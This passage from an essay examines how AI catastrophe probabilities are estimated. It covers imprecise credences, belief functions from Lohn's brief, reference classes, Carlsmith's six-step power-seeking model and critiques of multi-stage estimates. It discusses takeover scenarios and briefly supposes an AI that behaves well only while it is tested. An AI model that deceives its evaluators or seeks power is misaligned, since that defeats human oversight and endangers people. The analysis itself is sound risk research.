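Ellsberg put such choices to leading economists and statisticians and gave them time to reconsider. Some, like Paul Samuelson, kept to the principle. Others, including Savage himself, broke it and stood by their choices after seeing the conflict. Zappia (2015) writes in *Daniel Ellsberg on the Ellsberg Paradox* that the example cast doubt on the normative value of Savage's theory, meaning its value as a standard for how people ought to choose, so it was more than a report of human error. Ellsberg did not think that people ought to avoid ambiguity. He considered the minority who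 preferred the ambiguous bets just as reasonable.

Howard Raiffa, a decision theorist at Harvard, suggested a remedy for bettors who dislike the unknown proportion of black to yellow. They can toss a fair coin and bet on black if it lands heads and on yellow if it lands tails. Their chance of winning is then one in three whatever the mixture in the urn, the same as for a bet on red. This is a good argument when the bettor is free to choose the colour, but it doesn't carry over to AI, because nobody can toss a coin to decide whether society will be exposed to catastrophe or to its opposite.

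The Encyclopedia also reports an explanation from Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein, who propose that people treat an unknown proportion as one that somebody may have rigged against them, as it often would be in real life. It adds that some experiments have found the pattern less often than textbooks suggest. Even so, the urn example shows that a careful person can treat a probability of one third differently depending on the evidence behind it. Subjective expected value doesn't allow for this difference because it uses only one credence per event.

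### A range in place of a number

One response is to allow imprecise credences, which are belief states that philosophers represent by a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. For Ellsberg's urn, the credence in red is one third, and the credences in black and in yellow each run from zero to two thirds. The American philosopher Isaac Levi developed the idea from the 1970s onwards, and the statistician Peter Walley built a full theory of statistics on it in 1991.

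James Joyce, whose theorem on coherence came up earlier, interprets the set as a committee. Each member holds precise probabilities that the evidence doesn't rule out, and updates them by conditioning. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. The committee contains more information than the ranges do. In the urn example, each member's probabilities for black and yellow add up to two thirds, so a member who gives black a low probability gives yellow a high one. You can't tell this from two ranges of 0 to two thirds.

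A range also explains why someone might pay no more than $20 for a $100 ticket but refuse to sell it for less than $40. In Walley's theory, that person's credence runs from 0.2 to 0.4. Ranges can explain indecision too. If you are indifferent between two options, adding a dollar to one makes you prefer it, but if you are undecided, it may not. Someone whose range for a ticket runs from 10% to 80% may have no preference between the ticket and $45, and still have none when the offer rises to $46.

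The main argument for ranges is that the evidence sometimes doesn't support a precise probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, illustrates this with a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any precise probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems unsupported. Levi wrote that a definite number in such a case would be "unwarranted and arbitrary". He and Joyce thought that even a being with unlimited computing power should decline to give one on the same evidence, so the problem isn't that people are too slow or too muddled to find the right number. Irving's 10% to 90% looks like a range of this kind, and Levi would presumably have told him to keep it instead of taking the average.

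A reply to *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes that the evidence about AI is so thin. It argues that the everyday world holds more than enough information about algorithms, economics and geopolitics for an ideal reasoner to reach a definite view on AI doom, just as scientists who had never seen an asteroid hit a planet could still work out the consequences from physics. If so, experts disagree because of their own limits. But those scientists could use laws that other collisions have tested, and nobody has a comparable theory of how a superintelligence would behave. It is also hard to check what an ideal reasoner would conclude, because no such reasoner exists.

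Ranges are useful even to people who prefer single numbers. Suppose someone gives 60% to superintelligence arriving by 2040 and 70% to governments having no effective controls by then, but has no idea how the two are connected. The chance of both is somewhere between 30% and 60%. It can't be higher than the chance of the less likely event, and it can't be lower than 30% because the two probabilities add up to 130%. If they multiply the numbers to get 42%, they are assuming that neither event makes the other more or less likely.

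One weakness of a range is that it replaces one exact number with two. If the evidence can't justify choosing 45% over 46%, it surely can't justify a lower limit of 10% over one of 11%. Some defenders of ranges make the limits vague as well, which is more honest but loses much of the clarity that numbers offered.

### Elga's two bets

Elga argues that ranges fail when people have to act on them. He offers you two bets on the same event, such as rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. You know in advance that he will offer you B straight after A. If you take both, you are certain to gain $5.

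If your credence in rain is a precise number *p*, A is worth 15 − 25*p* dollars on average and B is worth 25*p* − 10. You should take A if *p* is below 60% and B if it is above 40%, so you should always take at least one. If your credence instead runs from 10% to 80%, A is worth anything from $12.50 down to −$5, and B anything from −$7.50 up to $10. It then seems permissible to refuse each bet, because each may be a bad one. But if you refuse both, you get nothing, when taking both would have earned you $5 for certain.

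The defender of ranges needs a rule against refusing both bets, and Elga argues that every candidate has a fault. One rule requires people to bet as if their credence were the midpoint of the range. The ticket that pays $100 if the item is toothpaste is then worth exactly $45, but if evidence can fix an exact price, the defender has no reason to object to an exact probability. Under another rule, refusing A narrows your range to 60% to 80%, so that you will accept B. By the same reasoning, putting on a raincoat would make you more confident of rain, although you have learned nothing about the weather. Under a third, refusing A commits you to accepting B. Elga answers that a person who cares only about money has the same reasons for and against B whether or not anyone offered her A. He concludes that a perfectly rational person has precise credences, though he allows that two rational people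 with the same evidence may have different ones.

Two years later, in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012), he withdrew part of the argument. He accepted that it does not work against one rule for ranges, which tells people to choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. Someone with a range of 10% to 80% who follows this rule can look ahead. If she refuses A, she will also refuse B, whose lowest expected value is −$7.50, and get nothing. If she takes A, she will then take B, because A alone has a lowest expected value of −$5 while the pair is worth $5 for certain. She therefore takes both. The philosopher Jake Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not be Sharp*, and Sahlin and Paul Weirich had made the same point.

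In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) argue instead that Elga's assumptions about rationality are too strong and that a reasonable person may refuse both bets. The Encyclopedia reports that Elga's reasoning would also require him to deny that any two goods are incomparable, since people who can't compare a career in music with one in law can also make a series of choices that leaves them worse off. Elga thinks anyone who vividly imagines a person turning down a guaranteed $5 will agree with him, but admits he has no further argument.

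His objection seems strongest as a warning against using different ends of a range for different decisions. A government whose range for an AI disaster runs from 1% to 50% might decline to pay for a safeguard because the risk may be only 1%, then ban a profitable AI project because the risk may be 50%. Each decision is defensible by itself, but the government might have done better at every probability in the range by paying for the safeguard and allowing the project.

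### When learning makes things worse

As Elga points out, people who follow the rule that rescues ranges from his bets will sometimes pay to avoid information. A puzzle by the philosopher Roger White shows how this can happen. Someone knows whether a statement is true, and you know nothing about it. That person writes the statement on one side of a fair coin and its denial on the other, with whichever is true on the heads side, and then paints over the markings that show which side is heads. Before the toss, your credence in heads is 50%. The coin lands with the statement facing up. It has landed heads if and only if the statement is true, so your credence in heads has to match your credence in the statement, which runs from 0 to 100%. Your credence in heads would also have to run from 0 to 100% if the denial had landed face up.

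Suppose you hold a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails, and you may cancel it after looking at the coin. At a 50% chance of heads, the bet is worth $1 on average. Once you have looked, its lowest expected value is −$10, so the rule tells you to cancel it. Looking therefore costs you $1 on average whatever you see, and you would pay up to $1 to avoid looking.

The usual defence is that every member of the committee behaves sensibly. A member who is nearly sure the statement is true should take its appearance as a sign of heads, while one who is nearly sure it is false should take its appearance as a sign of tails. They already disagreed about the statement, and the coin has only made that disagreement relevant to the bet. This explains why the range widens, but a wider range is still awkward advice for a government deciding whether to pay for research on AI risk.

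A very wide range can also make learning impossible. Enough evidence will narrow a range of 1% to 50%, just as it would bring together two people who started at those figures. But a range of 0 to 100% never narrows, because for any level of confidence, some member of the committee started low enough or high enough to end up at it. Walley regarded this as the proper result of complete ignorance and recommended starting a little inside the extremes. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that the problem does not affect a large class of imprecise credences. If the range starts inside the extremes, however, its starting limits matter a good deal. Three independent pieces of evidence, each ten times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not, would raise a lower limit of 1% to 91%, but a lower limit of 0.01% to only 9%.

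### A die with three unseen faces

Another approach is to score the evidence for and against a catastrophe separately. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026) recommends this for debates about AI. His brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, uses a theory that the statistician Arthur Dempster and the mathematician Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s.

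Suppose you have seen only three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Lohn puts the Belief in a star on the next roll, which is the weight of evidence for it, at 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces. The Plausibility, which is how far the evidence leaves room for a star, is 4/6, because four faces have or may have one. Asked for a probability, you might assume that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones and say 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures your ignorance, and it closes once you have seen all six faces.

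A courtroom example shows how this differs from probability. If a witness who is 80% reliable accuses Colonel Mustard, the Belief in his guilt is 0.8 and the Belief in his innocence is 0. The remaining 0.2 supports neither side, because an unreliable witness may still be right.

Lohn writes an expert's opinion on AI catastrophe as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the evidence for catastrophe, N is the evidence against it, I is the ignorance, and the three add up to 1. Belief in catastrophe is C, and Plausibility is C + I, or 1 − N. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], which gives a Belief of 1/6 and a Plausibility of 4/6.

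Lohn then asks what an expert who gives a 25% probability of catastrophe might mean. The expert's triplet could be [0.25, 0.75, 0], which describes somebody who claims to have all the relevant information and considers catastrophe mostly implausible. It could also be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], which describes somebody who has hardly any evidence either way and for whom the Plausibility of catastrophe is 0.997. Lohn converts triplets to probabilities with the formula C/(C + N), which gives 0.25 for both, so a minister who heard only "25%" would not know how much evidence the expert claims to have.

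The example depends heavily on that formula. The formula leaves out I, which assumes that what the expert doesn't know would split for and against in the same proportion as what they do know. That may be reasonable for a die with half its faces showing, but in the second triplet it means using 0.4% of the total to decide how to split the other 99.6%. Lohn says in a footnote that ignorance effectively acts like a uniform prior of 0.5. If we take that literally and split the ignorance evenly, the probability is C + I/2, which is still 0.25 for the first triplet but 0.499 for the second. Under this rule, an expert who says 25% can't have an ignorance above 0.5, so the second triplet couldn't produce that number.

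Lohn's formula also gives odd results when there is no evidence against catastrophe. He suggests that some experts who say 25% may be stating a Belief rather than a probability, and so mean [0.25, 0, 0.75]. The formula converts this triplet to a probability of 100%, and does the same for [0.001, 0, 0.999]. For complete ignorance, [0, 0, 1], the formula is undefined because it divides zero by zero.

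The choice of conversion also affects Lohn's account of disagreement. He shows that two groups whose probabilities are 0.1% and 25% could have the same Belief in catastrophe, with triplets of [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would agree on the case for catastrophe and differ only on the case against it and on how much they don't know. If we split the ignorance evenly, the same triplets become about 25% and 50%, and a 250-fold disagreement shrinks to a twofold one. Splitting evenly isn't the correct rule either, since it is the principle of indifference again and depends on how we divide up the outcomes. The evidence doesn't determine which conversion to use, so when a triplet is mostly ignorance, the probability an analyst reports depends largely on the conversion they chose.

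### Two experts at 15% and 20%

Lohn's brief also shows how to combine opinions. Suppose one expert is 15% confident of catastrophe and another is 20% confident. The combined result depends on what their remaining 85% and 80% represent.

If the remainder is ignorance, the triplets are [0.15, 0, 0.85] and [0.2, 0, 0.8]. Neither expert offers any evidence against catastrophe. The combined ignorance is 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, so the combined Belief is 0.32, higher than either expert's.

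If the remainder is evidence against catastrophe, the triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], and the experts partly contradict each other. Multiplying their scores gives 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29 for conflict. Lohn compares two rules that treat the conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and divides the other two scores by 1 − 0.29, which gives [0.042, 0.958, 0]. The rule of Ronald Yager, an American computer scientist, counts the conflict as ignorance and gives [0.03, 0.68, 0.29].

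Finally, Lohn supposes that an analyst considers both experts only 30% reliable. The analyst therefore multiplies their scores by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives [0.045, 0.255, 0.7] and [0.06, 0.24, 0.7]. The first two columns of results below are Lohn's, and the last two convert his combined triplets into probabilities using the two formulas.

| Meaning of the other 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility | C/(C + N) | C + I/2 |
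|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.042 | 0.18 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| Evidence against, 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.33 |

Estimates of 15% and 20% from two experts can thus yield a joint probability anywhere from 4% to 100%. Lohn would say, reasonably, that this is a reason to ask the experts what they meant. But such a wide range also makes it easy for an analyst who wants a particular answer to get it.

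The rule combines 15% and 20% into 4% because it treats the experts as independent sources who have each found evidence against catastrophe, and two such findings count for more than one. AI experts are seldom independent in this way, since they read the same papers and often each other's work. For experts who have judged the same evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which takes the geometric mean of their scores and rescales the results to add up to 1. Applied to [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0], it gives about 17%.

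Treating dependent experts as independent can also inflate a risk estimate. If ten colleagues each arrive at [0.15, 0, 0.85] after reading the same worrying report, Dempster's rule gives them a combined Belief of 0.80, even though their only evidence is that one report.

### Paradoxes of combination

Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give paradoxical results and cites the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, whose best-known example concerns two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and each allows a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Dempster's rule discards the diagnoses on which they conflict, leaving only the tumour, which both consider possible. The combined result is that the patient certainly has a tumour, though both doctors thought this very unlikely.

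The same thing could happen with AI. If one expert gives 99% to lasting prosperity and 1% to extinction, and another gives 99% to a long stagnation in AI and 1% to extinction, Dempster's rule makes extinction certain. Yager's rule avoids this by treating the conflict as ignorance, but it gives extinction a Belief of 0.0001 and a Plausibility of 1. The combined result then contains no evidence against extinction, even though both experts called it unlikely.

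The result is partly due to the inputs, because each expert has given the other's favourite outcome no chance. If both allow it just 0.1%, and lower their own favourite to 98.9%, Dempster's rule gives extinction a probability of about 5%, which is no longer absurd but is still five times the probability either expert gave it. Ordinary probability theory has the same problem with zeros, and multiplying the experts' probabilities together would give the same results here.

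If we use Yager's rule to combine experts' opinions two at a time, the result can depend on the order. Suppose two experts are certain of catastrophe and one is certain of safety. If we combine one pessimist with the optimist, the result is total ignorance, and adding the other pessimist then makes catastrophe certain. But if we combine the two pessimists first and then add the optimist, the result is total ignorance. Combining all the experts at once avoids this problem, but only if everyone using the rule knows to do so.

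Lohn defends Belief and Plausibility as a better way to think and talk about risk, but he doesn't claim that they will be more accurate than probabilities. He calls both kinds of number attempts to quantify the unknowable. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist and a frequent critic of the theory behind them, agrees that it offers a rich language for describing evidence. Lohn advises policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, and also to ask how strong the evidence is for and against it. The answers are useful even to people who don't use Dempster's rule. Plausibility needs careful handling, however. For the expert with [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997 and safety has one of 0.999, so campaigners on either side could quote an alarming or a comforting figure from the same triplet.

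### Outcomes nobody has thought of

Lohn suggests measuring an expert's ignorance by asking what fraction of the necessary information they have. Someone who has seen three faces of a die knows they have seen half, because a die has six. For superintelligence, nobody knows how much information is necessary, so nobody can say what fraction of it they have.

Philosophers use the term "unawareness" for not having thought of a possible outcome at all. It differs from being unsure about an outcome, because people can only assign probabilities to outcomes they have thought of. Someone in 1930 who listed the ways humanity might end would probably not have thought of nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks the sunlight. Without having thought of it, they would have had no credence in it, which is different from having a low credence or a range from 0 to 100%. Representing their beliefs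 with a set of probability assignments instead of one doesn't help, because every assignment in the set covers the same list of outcomes.

A forecaster can try to cover the gap with an entry for "something else". For p(doom) this works up to a point, because humanity either dies out or doesn't, and the chance of extinction includes extinction by routes that nobody has imagined. But the forecaster still has to choose a number for those routes without knowing what they are. To update on new evidence, they also need to know how likely that evidence would be if "something else" were true, and nobody can know that for an unspecified possibility. If a new idea then turns up, such as an AI system that behaves well only while people are testing it, the forecaster can't work out a credence for it by conditioning, because they had no earlier credence in it to update.

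It is unclear whether unawareness should raise or lower an estimate, because there may be remedies as well as dangers that nobody has thought of. Some people infer that our estimates of any action's long-run effects are so imprecise that no action is better than another from an impartial point of view. A July 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which borrows Elga's title, *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, dismisses this argument because it relies on imprecise probabilities. If Elga is right, that may well defeat the inference, but people would still be unaware of the same outcomes. A person with a sharp p(doom) of 10% has either left unimagined dangers and remedies out of it or allowed for them by guessing how often, in the past, the important thing turned out to be one that nobody had listed.

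## Estimates built from past cases and step-by-step models

Some people have tried to base a p(doom) on something firmer than personal opinion, such as the record of past disasters or a chain of smaller questions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argued in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no such attempt can succeed. When they republished it in October 2026, they wrote in a new introduction that current estimates were "no more rigorous" than the old ones.

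### Past cases, theory and judgment

Narayanan and Kapoor say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, a theory or judgment. An insurer uses past cases. Someone who accepts that dice are symmetrical can use that theory to calculate the chance of throwing two sixes without throwing them. A forecaster with neither past cases nor a theory must rely on judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, judgment still needs evidence, but the forecaster doesn't have to explain what that evidence is. They also doubt that a good track record on other questions could show skill at forecasting very rare events.

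Narayanan and Kapoor accept probabilities for asteroid impacts, although no asteroid has ever wiped out humanity. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know roughly how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises. They can extend this relation to impacts larger than any on record, because large rocks obey the same laws of motion as small ones. They can then estimate how much energy would cause a global catastrophe and how often an impact of that size should happen. For superintelligence, there is no long series of smaller cases, and no tested law connects the behaviour of today's systems with that of far more capable ones. Some researchers have tried to predict when AI will match people by estimating how much computation a human brain performs. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the assumptions behind this far shakier than those about asteroids, and point out that such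 a prediction wouldn't show whether people could control the system.

Even plentiful data may not help without a theory. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal cites a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks in which the chance of a given death toll falls along a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales. Extending that line to the whole human population gives terrorism a 3 in a billion chance of causing extinction within 50 years. titotal advises against taking this estimate seriously. The data cover three orders of magnitude in death tolls and the line is extended over another seven, so making it steeper by just 0.5 would lower the estimate more than 3,000-fold. titotal adds that the asteroid calculation covers only the natural part of the risk, since nobody can reliably estimate whether people would manage to deflect the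 asteroid.

An employee of Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that people can usefully forecast events with no clear reference class. The employee gave Russia's invasion of Ukraine as an example. While newspapers contradicted one another, the combined forecast on Metaculus rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, before Russia invaded on 24 February.

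The reply also argues that people can use numbers to see what would change their minds. In its example, a sceptic puts AI doom at one in a million and a worried person puts it at 10%. If an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day, the sceptic would move to one in 1,000 and the worried person only to 10.2%, because the sceptic had given such an attack a 1% chance and the worried person 80%. But the sceptic's numbers are inconsistent. A 1% chance of the attack and a one in 1,000 chance of doom after it imply a chance of doom of at least one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure. This error somewhat supports the employee's case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had only called the risk "negligible".

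Still, the reply doesn't offer another way to justify a probability. Forecasters in early 2022 could consult Russia's earlier invasions and reports of troops on the border, and they learned within weeks whether Russia would invade Ukraine. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that past cases can help with such political events. They describe the uniqueness of human extinction from AI as a matter of degree, so their argument depends on how much it differs from events people have counted.

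### Species, revolutions and accidents

*AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most systematic attempt to find past cases. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The paper collects reference classes for extinction and for AI capturing humanity's resources. Freitas-Groff knew of no earlier attempt and thought this was largely because superhuman AGI is "in a real sense unprecedented".

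One possible reference class is the extinction of species. If a species lasts a million years on average, its chance of dying out in a given century is about one in 10,000. A narrower class would include only the other kinds of human, such as Neanderthals, that were alive when *Homo sapiens* spread across the world, all of which have died out. When a reader proposed this class in the forum discussion of *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff answered that its base rate was very unclear, though probably similar to his figure for species in general.

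Both classes leave out the fact that people design AI. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, points out that people can control much of the process that produces AI, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution. He adds that greater intelligence doesn't always bring control, since chimpanzees are smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice.

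Past transformations of society, such as the industrial revolution, seem closer to the subject, but there are very few of them. We might count two, the arrival of farming and of industry, and humanity survived both. If we start by treating every possible risk of extinction per transformation as equally likely, as in the earlier example of a coin with an unknown bias, the chance that the next one kills everybody is 1 in 4. If we instead treat AI as the latest of 1,000 important inventions, the same rule gives about 1 in 1,000. We can't learn much about AI from either number, because earlier inventions such as the plough and the steam engine could not make their own plans.

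Accidents and other disasters are more numerous. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* counts 11 events that each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade. Humanity survived all of them, so using them to estimate the frequency of extinction requires the same kind of extrapolation as the terrorism line. Most accidents are also passive. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up, as Carlsmith says, but it isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI system that sought power might resist the people trying to stop it. We could count deaths caused by AI so far, but titotal expects this would give a very low risk estimate that applied only to present technology.

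Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that none of these classes provides evidence about whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it, though they accept that history can offer qualitative insights. Estimates based on these classes range from one in 10,000 to near certainty, so the result depends largely on which class a forecaster chooses, and that choice is a matter of judgment.

### Carlsmith's six steps

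A forecaster can also divide the question into steps and estimate each one. Joseph Carlsmith did this in a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that can make and carry out plans, understand how power works, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated the probability of each step assuming that all the earlier steps had happened. The last two columns below change each of these probabilities by ten percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%.

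| By 2070 | Carlsmith | Ten points lower | Ten points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 55% | 75% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% | 70% | 90% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 55% | 75% |
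| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 30% | 50% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 85% | 100% |
| All six | 5% | 2% | 13% |

Carlsmith's six probabilities multiply to 5.1%. He would add a percentage point or two for scenarios that don't fit all six steps, and he called the estimate "highly-unstable". In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%, but gave no new values for the steps at the time. Raising each step's probability by eight percentage points, up to a maximum of 100%, would bring the product above 10%.

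Few people could confidently say whether a step is 40% or 50% likely, yet shifts of that size produce an eightfold difference between the low and high results. Moving every step in the same direction is a severe test, because independent errors would partly cancel out. But the errors may be correlated, since someone who is too optimistic about building safe systems may well be too optimistic about containing unsafe ones.

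The chain helps locate disagreements, because two people who arrive at 2% and 13% can compare their steps and argue about the one where they differ most. But each of the six numbers is still a judgment. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) divides the risk into four parts and finds no close analogy from which to estimate any of them. It offers illustrative scenarios instead, including one matched to Yann LeCun's views in which three of the parts are 1% each. Filling in a model this way describes someone's opinion in more detail but doesn't test it.

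### Too many steps, or too few ways out

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks long chains of steps usually make estimates too low. His main example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver had listed six stages and given Trump a 50% chance of surviving each, which multiplies to 1.6%. By late March, according to Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, Trump had passed four of them. By Silver's estimates, he had a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets gave him 75%.

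Silver doesn't seem to have allowed for what each success would reveal. Suppose half of all candidates are strong and pass each stage 90% of the time, and the rest are weak and pass 10% of the time. An unknown candidate has a 50% chance of passing the first stage. But a candidate who passes it is probably strong, and so has an 82% chance of passing the next. The chance of passing all six is about 27%, not 1.6%. Multiplying probabilities is sound as long as each one is estimated assuming the earlier steps succeeded.

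Yudkowsky also complains that people avoid extreme probabilities. In a passage that *Multiple Stage Fallacy* quotes, he warns that enough stages can "drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero". Someone who never gives any step more than 90% will get at most 53% for a chain of six steps, 12% for 20 and 1.5% for 40, even if every step is certain.

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of whether cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman defends the method in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*. He says that he wanted cryonics to work and had decided what probability would persuade him to sign up before he built the model. He thinks that going through the steps helps people notice obstacles they would otherwise overlook. titotal similarly observes that long campaigns did defeat earlier outsiders such as Herman Cain, whose chances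 anyone who ignored the stages would have overestimated. One failed forecast and one open question can't show how often step-by-step estimates mislead. Carlsmith at least made each of his probabilities conditional on the earlier steps, and added an appendix on the problems of arguments with many steps.

The opposite mistake is to list many separate routes to a disaster. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains that small overestimates of each route's probability then add up. Ten independent routes with a 3% chance each give a total risk of 26%. If the true chance of each is 0.3%, the total is only 3%, but a forecaster reluctant to go below 1% for any route will not reach that figure.

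Other critics say that chains like Carlsmith's omit ways the outcome could be good. *What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do?* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that AI with the wrong goals would probably cooperate with people or keep away from them, as powerful rivals often do. Carlsmith allows for this in his fifth step, where he gives a 60% chance that power-seeking AI does not end up disempowering humanity, so the objection is about whether that probability is right. But a list of only the things that must go wrong may not prompt anyone to think about how disaster could be avoided.

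A paper from October 2026 makes recovery an explicit part of the calculation. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate the risk of extinction and instead examine what would have to fail for different dangers to become permanent. They warn against multiplying the same factors, such as capability and autonomy, for every danger. A system with no autonomy would then get a risk of zero, although people could still use it to do enormous harm. Their accounting is

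P(permanent disaster) = P(catastrophe) × (1 − *Q*) + P(permanent disaster without a catastrophe)

where *Q* is the chance that humanity avoids permanent disaster if a catastrophe happens. The last term covers cases such as people gradually handing over authority until they can't take it back. If a catastrophe has a 10% chance, *Q* is 80% and the gradual route has a 3% chance, the total is 5%. A chain that ended with the catastrophe would have given 10%, while one that included recovery but left out the gradual route would have given 2%.

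### Bates's 1.6%

In *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, Bates, whose background is in health economics, applied a statistical method to Carlsmith's chain. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate each step of an adapted version, which has no deadline and assumes that somebody invents AGI. Multiplying their average answers gives an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from out-of-control AI. When he asked for the overall probability directly, the average was 23.2%. For the 14 respondents who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Bates's own best estimate is much lower, at 1.6%.

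The difference comes from how Bates treated the spread of answers. He repeatedly drew one answer for each step and multiplied them, rather than multiplying the averages, then looked at the range of results. Most of the results were small, because a single low answer is enough to make the product low. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. For his headline figure he took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives very small results much more influence than an ordinary average does.

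A simpler chain shows why people dispute this. Suppose each of six steps has a 15% chance of being nearly impossible, with a probability of one in 1,000, and an 85% chance of having a probability of 80%. There is then a 62% chance that at least one step is nearly impossible, so we probably live in a world with almost no risk. Otherwise the risk is 26%. Averaging over both cases, as Irving did with his range, gives a credence in catastrophe of about 10%. If "nearly impossible" means one in 100,000 instead, that credence hardly changes, but the geometric mean of the odds becomes about 60 times smaller.

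A geometric mean can be a reasonable way to pool the opinions of people who have judged the same evidence. But Bates describes his results as different worlds we might be living in, and in that case someone deciding how much to spend on safety should use the ordinary average. Another weakness is that his random draws combine one person's view of one step with someone else's view of the next, which breaks any link between pessimism about one step and pessimism about another. But his advice to funders doesn't depend on the 1.6%. He wants them to spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low, and suggests starting with whether people could stop an AI system that already had substantial resources.

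### From 2.76% to 17.42%

A blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum published an itemised p(doom) of 2.76% in 2025 and one of 17.42% in 2026. In the later post, the blogger quotes the earlier one and identifies it as their own, but gives its result as 3.38%, apparently because they had raised the starting figure from 30.63% to 37.5% in another version. The adjustments applied to that figure were the same in both versions.

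Both estimates begin with a list of 11 claims that the podcaster Liron Shapira compiled, any of which might defeat the case for doom. In 2025 the blogger gave, for example, a 15% chance that AGI would not arrive by 2040 and a 20% chance that researchers could align superintelligence. The list led to a p(doom) of 30.63%. The blogger then multiplied this by 0.75 because past predictions of doom had failed, by 0.2 because superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) gave low estimates, and by 0.6 because AI developers and officials seemed calm. The blogger called these multipliers Bayes factors, but Bayes factors apply to odds, not probabilities. Applying them to the odds would have given 3.8%.

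By 2026 the figure from the list had risen to 42.22%. The blogger had become less confident that intelligence brings moral goodness, but had raised the chance that people would identify and stop a dangerous system from 20% to 30%. The adjustment for failed predictions was gone, partly because nobody would be alive to record a prediction of extinction that came true. So was the one for calm insiders, who had since begun to sound alarmed. Only the superforecasters remained, with a weight of 60%:

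0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

If the blogger had combined the numbers this way in 2025, the result would have been 12.8% instead of 2.76%. So about ten of the nearly 15 points of increase come from the change of method, and fewer than five from new views about AI. The blogger admits that the 60% weight is largely arbitrary. A weight of 80% would have given about 9%, and one of 40% about 26%. The formula also mixes two different events, since the superforecasters' 0.88% is their median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050, which is not how the blogger defines doom. Listing the items lets readers see all of this, but quoting the result to two decimal places suggests more precision than it has.

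### When the model itself is wrong

A calculated probability holds only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for mistakes. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report calculates that an experiment has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. If there is a 1% chance that the report is wrong, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is, the possibility of error alone adds a risk of one in 10,000, about 100 times the report's figure. In an example from Ord and colleagues, a calculated risk of one in a billion becomes about one in a million when the chance of a flaw and the risk given a flaw are each only one in 1,000.

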